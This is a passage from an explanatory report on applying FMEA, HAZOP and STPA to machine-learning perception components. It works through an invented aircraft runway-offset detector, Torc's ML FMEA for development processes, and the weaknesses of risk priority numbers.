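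A limit on prediction error would understate the severity of a "reverse" failure, in which the display shows the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline. If the aircraft is 2 metres left and the display shows 2 metres right, the prediction error is only 4 metres, half the 8-metre safety threshold. But the pilot then steers further left, and each correction increases the error. When the aircraft is 4 metres left, the display shows 4 metres right and the error has reached 8 metres.

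The new definitions also narrow the meaning of "other than". In the original method, it means complete substitution, which would cover a runway other than the one the controller assigned. Molloy and McDermid limit it to wrong classification, so it no longer covers a parallel runway correctly classed as a runway.

They tried the guidewords on paper, mainly on camera-based lane centring and radar-based adaptive cruise control. For lane centring, they examined six kinds of information on motorways, other main roads and urban streets. The effect of an error again depended on its direction. If the system overestimates the curvature of the next bend, the car slows more than necessary and another vehicle may cut in. If it underestimates the curvature, the car enters the bend too fast and may leave the road.

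The tables also show how easily an analyst can make a mistake. In the table for cruise control, a radar that overestimates the distance to the car in front lets the vehicle get too close, as expected. But in the table for automatic emergency braking, an overestimate makes the brakes act too early and an underestimate makes them act too late. These effects seem to be reversed, and a designer who relied on them would guard against underestimates, which are harmless, instead of overestimates.

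Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway, and reply that similar malfunctions still reach cars on the road. That is fair, but they chose the guidewords after studying reported malfunctions of that kind, so the examples cannot show how well the method finds new malfunctions.

### Looking for causes inside the model

In every row of the lane-centring tables, the cause that covers the network is "incorrect interpretation of camera data". This does little more than restate the failure, and an engineer can't tell from it what to change.

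EASA divides uncertainty into epistemic (from a lack of knowledge) and aleatory (from randomness in the data). The distinction is useful in the cause column because the two kinds call for different remedies. If the detector misreads wet runways because its training data included few of them, the remedy is to add more images of wet runways. EASA also treats uncertainty as epistemic when the operational design domain needs refinement, for example because it ignores parallel runways. Some aleatory uncertainty will remain whatever the developers do. If glare hides the centreline completely, more training images will not help, but a different camera or a limit on use might.

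EASA counts noisy labels and data collection errors as sources of aleatory uncertainty, but a second person can often find and correct a wrong label. When that is possible, checking the labels is better than accepting the error as noise.

EASA leaves epistemic uncertainty to the assurance of data and training, so an FMEA worksheet can have a number for sensor noise but none for a kind of runway that nobody thought to include in the data.

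In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues look for causes at three levels: the whole system, the development and deployment of the model, and the model's internal layers. They add guidewords such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data an attacker has altered). They treat each layer of a small network as a separate part, and group the layers of a larger one into blocks such as feature extraction and object detection.

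One test case for failure modes and effects analysis is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. At the system level, a brief loss of camera data could leave the vehicle without commands while the current pushed it off course. An acoustic system could guide the vehicle during such a loss. At lower levels, the analysis traced low accuracy to wrong labels, and wrong outputs to poor settings inside the network.

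These lower levels give engineers something to correct but are only weakly connected to the vehicle's behaviour. "Low prediction accuracy" and "wrong outputs" do not specify whether the vehicle misses the dock or detects one where there is none. Qi and colleagues link the levels partly by matching guidewords, so "no localisation" suggests a link to "no action", but they acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that uses probabilities to connect causes and consequences, but its numbers are only illustrative.

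The innermost level has a more basic problem, because analysts use HAZOP to find deviations from what the designers intended, and nobody specified the values inside a network's layers.

An attacker could produce the same biased offset as wet glare by placing white strips beside the centreline, and the effect on the pilot would be the same. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose assessing hazards and deliberate threats in one workflow for neural networks in automated cars. In a worksheet, the analyst can put the attack and the glare in the same row if the analyst lists them as separate causes.

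### A worksheet for the runway detector

The worksheet below covers the constituent's output and the check that can mark it invalid. It assumes the aircraft compares the detector's offset with a satellite position, and that the display discards any offset more than 0.4 seconds old. The first part records what each failure mode does.

| Mode | Loss or malfunction | Causes | Local effect | Effect on the landing function |
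|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No output | Loss | Processor halt; camera failure; network misses the runway | Blank display | Pilot lands by eye or goes around; minor in clear weather |
| 2. Late output | Loss if discarded, malfunction if shown | Overloaded processor; slow image transfer | Offset describes an earlier position | Corrections lag behind the aircraft's movement |
| 3. Repeated value | Malfunction | Frozen camera; software resends the last value | Offset stops following the aircraft | Pilot may not notice a drift |
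| 4. Biased offset | Malfunction | Wet glare; too few wet runways in training; displaced camera; corrupted weight | Steady offset, wrong by 9 metres | Pilot steers towards the runway edge; could be hazardous in poor visibility |
| 5. False runway | Malfunction | Taxiway that resembles a runway | Offset measured from the taxiway | Pilot may line up with the taxiway |
| 6. Correct offset from the wrong runway | No failure of the network; malfunction of the landing function | Detector has no information about the assigned runway | Accurate offset from a parallel runway | Pilot may land on a runway without clearance |
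| 7. Good output marked invalid | Loss | False alarm from the monitor; satellite error | Blank display | Same as mode 1, but perhaps more often |

The second part records how the aircraft or crew could detect each failure mode, what sources could provide its rate, and what would reduce the risk.

| Mode | Detection | Source of rate evidence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No output | Pilot sees the blank | Hardware service records; tests for missed runways | Spare detector with its own camera and processor; go-around |
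| 2. Late output | Time stamp on each image | Timing tests on the aircraft's computer | Discard old outputs |
| 3. Repeated value | Image counter; long run of identical offsets | Camera service records; tests with deliberately frozen images | Blank the display |
| 4. Biased offset | Comparison with satellite position; pilot's view in clear weather | Test approaches with known positions, counted separately for wet glare; hardware records | Satellite comparison; limits on use; retraining |
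| 5. False runway | Comparison with an airport map | Test approaches beside taxiways | Require a match with the map |
| 6. Correct offset from the wrong runway | Comparison with the assigned runway's position | Traffic records for parallel runways; trials with crews | Give the system the assigned runway |
| 7. Good output marked invalid | Pilot sees the blank, but only a later review shows that the offset was good | Monitor's false alarms on ordinary approaches | Hold the last good value briefly; improve the monitor |

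The seven modes require several kinds of evidence, and an average accuracy figure could not replace them. Testing more images would not fix a slow processor, and a perfect score on labelled images would not reduce the risk of calculating an offset from the wrong runway.

One failure mode may also need evidence from more than one source. In the earlier invented figures, wet glare led to misleading runs of errors on 0.029% of approaches. If a displaced camera caused the same bias on one approach in a million, the combined rate would be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, nearly all of it from the network. A conventional worksheet that counted only the camera would give a figure almost 300 times too low.

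The detection column changes the result again. If the satellite comparison fails on one approach in 1,000, independently of glare, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches have an undetected bias. With one approach per two-hour flight, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, still slightly above the limit for a hazardous condition. The manufacturer would need a more reliable comparison or a restriction on landing in wet glare.

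The worksheet relies on a spare detector only for a missing output. ECSS likewise advises against using one machine-learning instance to compensate for another.

### Where the worksheet falls short

Studying one failure mode at a time can miss a hazard that arises from small deviations in several parts. Suppose the offset is wrong by 2.5 metres, within the 3-metre requirement, and arrives 0.4 seconds late, within the display's limit. If the aircraft is drifting at 1.5 metres per second in the direction that increases the error, the displayed offset is wrong by 3.1 metres, which exceeds the requirement. Neither deviation would have a row in the analysis table, because each is within its own limit.

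Such interactions can be fatal. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. According to Molloy and McDermid, the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her in the seconds before the crash and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path properly. An analyst who studied only the classifier might have treated a brief change of class as a minor fault.

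The effect of a failure mode also depends on the scene. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the driving system's decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A false obstacle in the next lane may not change that decision. Similarly, a 9-metre error does little harm if the pilot is already steering by eye.

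Analysts can split a row by scene, but the worksheet soon becomes unmanageable. Seven modes, three levels of visibility, two runway widths and three distances would give 126 rows. Molloy and McDermid warn of this "combinatorial explosion" and suggest choosing a suitable level of detail and skipping guidewords that only repeat earlier results. For the runway detector, a sensible worksheet would split the biased offset by visibility and distance, but keep the blank caused by a halted processor as a single row until the last part of the approach.

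A worksheet contains only the failure modes somebody thought of, which is its most serious limit. Guidewords help the analyst consider more possibilities, but they do not guarantee a complete list. Engineers can search test results for large errors that fit no existing row, and add rows after incidents in service.

A row missing from the analysis can affect the entire safety assessment. If analysts consider only a blank display, they may conclude that the detector needs little assurance. Carmakers face the same problem with components rated QM, or "quality management", the ISO 26262 category for functions that need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that manufacturers often exclude such AI components from rigorous evaluation. It argues that these components can still cause hazards through poor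 performance, because the analysis behind the rating covered only failures.

### Adding a top-down analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, begins with the accident and can find hazards in which no part has failed. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw the system's control loops. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or too late. Then they work out why a person or a computer might act that way.

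For the runway detector, one unsafe action is steering towards a runway that the controller has not assigned. The pilot might do this because the display shows an offset from the parallel runway, which the detector selected without receiving the controller's instruction. A diagram of the control loops shows the missing connection, even though every part in it works. Mode 6 is in the worksheet only because this hazard was already known.

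STPA is less suited than FMEA to examining the outputs in detail. An analyst who starts from "the pilot steers the wrong way" may not think of a frozen image counter or an offset with the wrong data type, and STPA does not produce failure rates. Analysts can therefore use STPA to establish what the landing function needs from the detector, and FMEA to check how each output might fail to provide it and how often.

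Molloy and McDermid likewise see merit in STPA for a whole vehicle but prefer to follow the flow of information when they analyse sensing. They have also found STPA limited where a driver and an automated system share control, although they think this can be fixed. Qi and colleagues find HAZOP easier to conduct and explain, citing an earlier comparison of methods on automatic emergency braking. They leave a version based on STPA for future work. Neither paper applies both approaches to the same system, so neither measures how many more hazards the combination would find or how much extra work it would take.

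The results of one analysis should also be used to update the other. If STPA leads the manufacturer to give the monitor the assigned runway, the FMEA needs to list a late runway change as another cause of mode 7. If a controller changes the runway late in the approach and the crew has no time to enter the new one, the monitor will blank a correct offset.

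## Failure modes and effects analysis of the development process

The worksheet for the runway detector lists too few wet runways in the training data as one cause of a biased offset, but it doesn't list why there were too few. Perhaps nobody asked for such images, the camera crew flew only in dry months, or somebody threw out images with glare because they looked defective. Each problem needs a different correction, and an engineer can't tell which one occurred by looking at the finished model. An analyst can look for these problems by applying FMEA to the development process, with a row for each way a step could go wrong.

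The argument for applying failure modes and effects analysis to the development process is that a frozen model's behaviour comes from its data, labels, design and training, so most of the mistakes behind its wrong outputs must enter there. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper on an industry panel, warn that a system may behave unpredictably in conditions that its training data omit, mislabel or underrepresent. They want engineers to keep established failure analysis but extend it to cover this dependence on data. Some wrong outputs, such as those caused by total glare, fall outside this analysis because they don't come from a mistake in any development step.

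### Process FMEA in manufacturing

Factories use process FMEA to prevent defects in what they make. A team of engineers and other people involved in the work goes through the process step by step, fills in a worksheet much like the one for a part, and notes which existing checks would catch each failure. They then score each failure for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*), usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

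RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

Suppose a worker leaves one bolt loose when mounting the detector's camera on the aircraft. The camera could shift in flight and bias the offset, so the team gives this failure a severity score of 8. Loose bolts are fairly rare (occurrence 3), and an inspection catches most of them (detection 4), so the RPN is 96. Using a wrench that records the torque on every bolt might lower the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 48.

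A factory can base the occurrence score on experience. If inspectors found 50 loose bolts in the last 100,000, the rate is 0.05%. A team developing a model may write only one data request, so it has no comparable count of how often it forgets something.

### Torc's ML FMEA

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to the process of developing machine-learning components. Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and the sixth works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company that Torc describes as its safety partner. Both companies have an interest in a widely accepted way to argue that learned components are safe. The paper starts from a gap in the standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists process-level FMEA as a suitable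 method but, according to the paper, offers little guidance.

The method divides development into eleven steps. For each step, the team asks what it should contribute, how it could fail, what could cause the failure, and which known practice would prevent or reveal it. The table gives shortened examples from the paper.

| Step | What could go wrong | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out necessary data | Define the problem clearly; consult domain experts; specify season, time of day and weather |
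| 2. Collect data | The data lack rare situations or do not match the request | Sample varied conditions; monitor the collection |
| 3. Ingest data | Data arrive late or incomplete | Automate the import; check integrity |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt or anomalous data go unnoticed | Check formats; look for outliers and dirty sensors |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning; record every change |
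| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings reduce performance | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | A single metric hides weaknesses | Use several metrics; study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | The computer on board is too limited; nobody can restore an earlier version | Set performance thresholds; provide a way back |
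| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative or derived from the training data | Collect independent data; test in the real world |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift; set ranges for safety indicators |

Step 9 also includes a warning against learning in service, because it could put untested behaviour into operation. A frozen model already meets this recommendation, since it does not learn in service.

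Torc has published a template for the analysis on GitHub, where anyone can use and change it. The columns for steps, failure modes, causes and practices are already filled in. The team adds the scores, the effect on the larger system, further actions and the person responsible for them. Guide words help generate the rows. For the step "Preprocess data", for example, the guide word "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing", with poor handling of missing values as the cause.

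In that example, the template lists insufficient preprocessing under a heading for failure modes of the model, but it is a failure of the process and could produce a blank, a biased offset or no error at all. The team therefore has to link each row to a row of the output worksheet. Some of the suggested practices also don't match the failures they are supposed to address. For an incorrect choice of algorithm, the paper suggests automatic tuning, which only adjusts the settings of whichever algorithm the team chose. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Torc's public presentation in June 2025, Schmitt suggested a more relevant practice, training two or three kinds of model in the same way and comparing the results.

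Labelling has no step of its own either, although wrong labels are an obvious source of wrong outputs. The team would have to put the two hundred mislabelled runway images under validation or preprocessing. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing the correct answers that the model learns from, and a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

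### The evidence that it works

The 2025 paper presents an argument and examples but no trial. It leaves a proof of concept to future work, and at the June event Schmitt described it as "really conceptual". He said Torc had been trying the method on one of its own models for several months. The 2026 paper describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and its abstract calls the method "proven". But the abstract reports no measured benefit, such as the number of data defects that teams would have missed without the method.

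As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a trial or a detailed criticism of the ML FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a related "AI-FMEA" that covers more causes, including unclear escalation paths and weak control of changes. These causes matter for data too. For example, a collection team may notice that it has too few examples of wet runways but have no way to reach someone who can delay the training.

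For now, the evidence supports at most the claim that the ML FMEA is a useful checklist. Its presenters claimed little more at the event, repeatedly saying that it was no silver bullet and could not replace a hazard analysis.

### Wet runways at night

Suppose the manufacturer extends the detector's operational design domain from daylight only to day and night. The data request lists night approaches and wet runways, but not the two together. The collection team delivers 100,000 images, of which 5,000 show night and 10,000 show a wet runway. Only 40 show both, and all 40 come from four seconds of a single approach. The developers then set aside a random fifth of the images for testing, including 8 of the 40.

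On wet asphalt at night, the network mistakes reflections for the runway's edge lights. It still gets the eight test images right because it was trained on nearly identical images taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, so the test does not reveal the error. In service, 2% of approaches are to wet runways at night, and on half of those the offset is wrong by 9 metres throughout the approach. That is 1% of all approaches, or 600 a month for a fleet that makes 60,000 monthly.

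Several steps could have revealed the gap, but others would have let it through.

| Step | Check | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | List combinations of conditions and set a minimum number of approaches for each | The request omits wet runways at night |
| 2. Collect data | Count the approaches for each combination | One approach, where the team might need 200 |
| 4. Validate data | Look for corrupt or badly formatted images | Nothing, because all 40 images are sound |
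| 6. Train model | Cross-validation on randomly chosen images | Nothing, because nearly identical images are in every part |
| 8. Analyse model | Report errors and the number of approaches for each combination | No errors, but only one approach |
| 10. Validate model | Fly 1,000 new approaches in the proportions expected in service | About 10 misleading approaches |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Compare recorded offsets with satellite positions | The bias, after it has misled pilots |

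The gap takes the least effort to catch in step 1. The paper's advice to consult domain experts is useful here, because an airline pilot would probably know how confusing the lights can look on a wet runway. But the team still has to decide which conditions to combine. Six conditions with three levels each have 729 full combinations, too many for the team to collect 200 approaches for each one. If the team covers just pairs of levels, such as "wet" with "night", there are only 135 combinations, and a single approach counts towards 15 of them.

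At step 8, the number of approaches matters as much as the number of errors. The eight correct test images amount to one independent trial, and one success shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%. An engineer who sees "0% errors" without the number of approaches could easily mistake it for evidence of a low failure rate.

Step 10 works only if the test team does not rely on the original request. Schmitt and colleagues call for an independent data set, but new images alone do not make the data independent of that request. A second team could fly 1,000 new approaches from the same list of conditions and never land on a wet runway at night if the list omits that condition.

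Even a thorough process needs a safeguard in operation. ECSS gives a similar example from space: a spacecraft's camera images become darker than anything in the training data, and the software can't find its docking target. The handbook calls for monitoring even when developers have considered this risk in training. A comparison with satellite navigation could blank the detector's wrong offset while the manufacturer bars use of the detector on wet runways at night and collects more images. ECSS also describes "shadow deployment", in which a new model runs alongside the old one but the system uses only the old one's output. Engineers could use it to check the retrained detector on real approaches before any pilot sees its offsets.

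### What the scores can hide

Suppose the team had scored the missing wet-night images before the detector entered service. Schmitt said at the June event that severity scores come from the analysis of the whole system, which in turn uses the occurrence scores. A biased offset could be hazardous, so the severity score would be 9.

Occurrence is harder to score. Advice for medical AI in Quality Digest suggests basing the score on validation data, so that 94% accuracy implies a failure rate of about 6%. In its test, the detector had no failures on wet runways at night, so occurrence gets the lowest score, 1. The team also trusts the test to reveal problems, so it gives detection a 2. The RPN is therefore 9 × 1 × 2 = 18. A delay in importing images has an RPN of 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 and goes to the top of the list.

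After a few months in service, the team might score the same missing images 9 × 8 × 9, or 648. The process that produced the detector has not changed, but the team has learned about the gap. The analysis was most reassuring where the data were weakest, because the gap in the test set caused the earlier low scores for both occurrence and detection.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ordinal. They rank failures, but a score of 4 need not mean twice as much as a score of 2. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy analysis, uses scales on which raising the occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the frequency, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Raising the detection score from 1 to 2 increases the chance of missing the failure twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. Either change doubles the RPN.

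| | Occurrence | Detection | *O* × *D* | Probability of an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 2 (0.02%) | 1 (0.01%) | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure B | 1 (0.01%) | 2 (0.2%) | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

If both failures are equally severe, they have the same RPN, although B goes undetected ten times as often.

The usual answer is to consider severity first. A contributor to HSE Blog, a workplace-safety site, recalls teams that celebrated reducing an RPN from 280 to 140 while ignoring a potentially fatal failure with an RPN of 90. The contributor would require action on any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. The 2019 handbook by the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaces the RPN with a table of action priorities that gives most weight to severity. Torc's template still uses the RPN. A severity-first rule would have put the missing wet-night images on the list for action despite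 their RPN of 18, provided someone had entered them in the analysis.

Another reply is to improve the scores. The 2026 paper on the ML FMEA introduces its own criteria for all three, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to replace personal judgement with data, including a deep-learning method that predicted faults in industrial equipment with about 95% accuracy. According to the review, however, such methods depend on representative data, which the team lacks if it has overlooked wet runways at night.

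Finally, a defender can say that the team uses the scores only to decide what to work on first. The radiotherapy report claims no more than that for its numbers, which it describes as a formal comparison. This defense is fair as long as the team eventually deals with the low-scoring rows too and nobody presents a low RPN as evidence of safety.

### Process FMEA and development assurance

Aviation addresses development errors through development assurance, without estimating how likely each error is. A manufacturer therefore can't skip the requirements review on the grounds that its engineers rarely make mistakes in requirements. The amount of work depends on how severe the possible effects are. For software, DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

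EASA's learning assurance extends this approach to data and training. It measures the model's performance, but not the rate of development errors. Engineers can find that the detector misleads pilots on 1% of approaches, but they cannot infer from that figure how often development teams forget to require data on wet runways at night.

Process FMEA can reasonably be considered a form of development assurance because it is a planned, systematic search for development errors and leaves a record that an auditor can check. It can also direct engineers to the right correction. A presenter at Torc's event pointed out that analysts often respond to a model's failure by recommending better training data, when the data may be fine and the labels systematically wrong.

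The argument against process FMEA is that it does not determine how much work is enough. The team writes the rows, assigns the scores and decides which rows to act on, whereas an assurance level comes with objectives set outside the team. The presenters seem to agree, since one said the required rigour has to come from the analysis of the whole system.

The same presenter suggested, with admittedly made-up numbers, that engineers could start from a system target of 10 failures per billion hours and derive how many images must be labeled correctly. Aviation's approach rightly avoids this step, since there is no general formula for converting wrong labels into failures per hour. The effect of a wrong label depends on which image it belongs to and on what the network learns from the others.

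Process FMEA therefore seems most useful within development assurance, for finding the checks that a particular model needs. The assurance level should then determine which checks are compulsory and which need an independent reviewer. For the runway detector, counting the approaches for each pair of conditions would be compulsory even if the team had given the missing images an occurrence score of 1. The reviewer would compare the list of conditions with the operational design domain, not with the data request, because the mistake was in the request.
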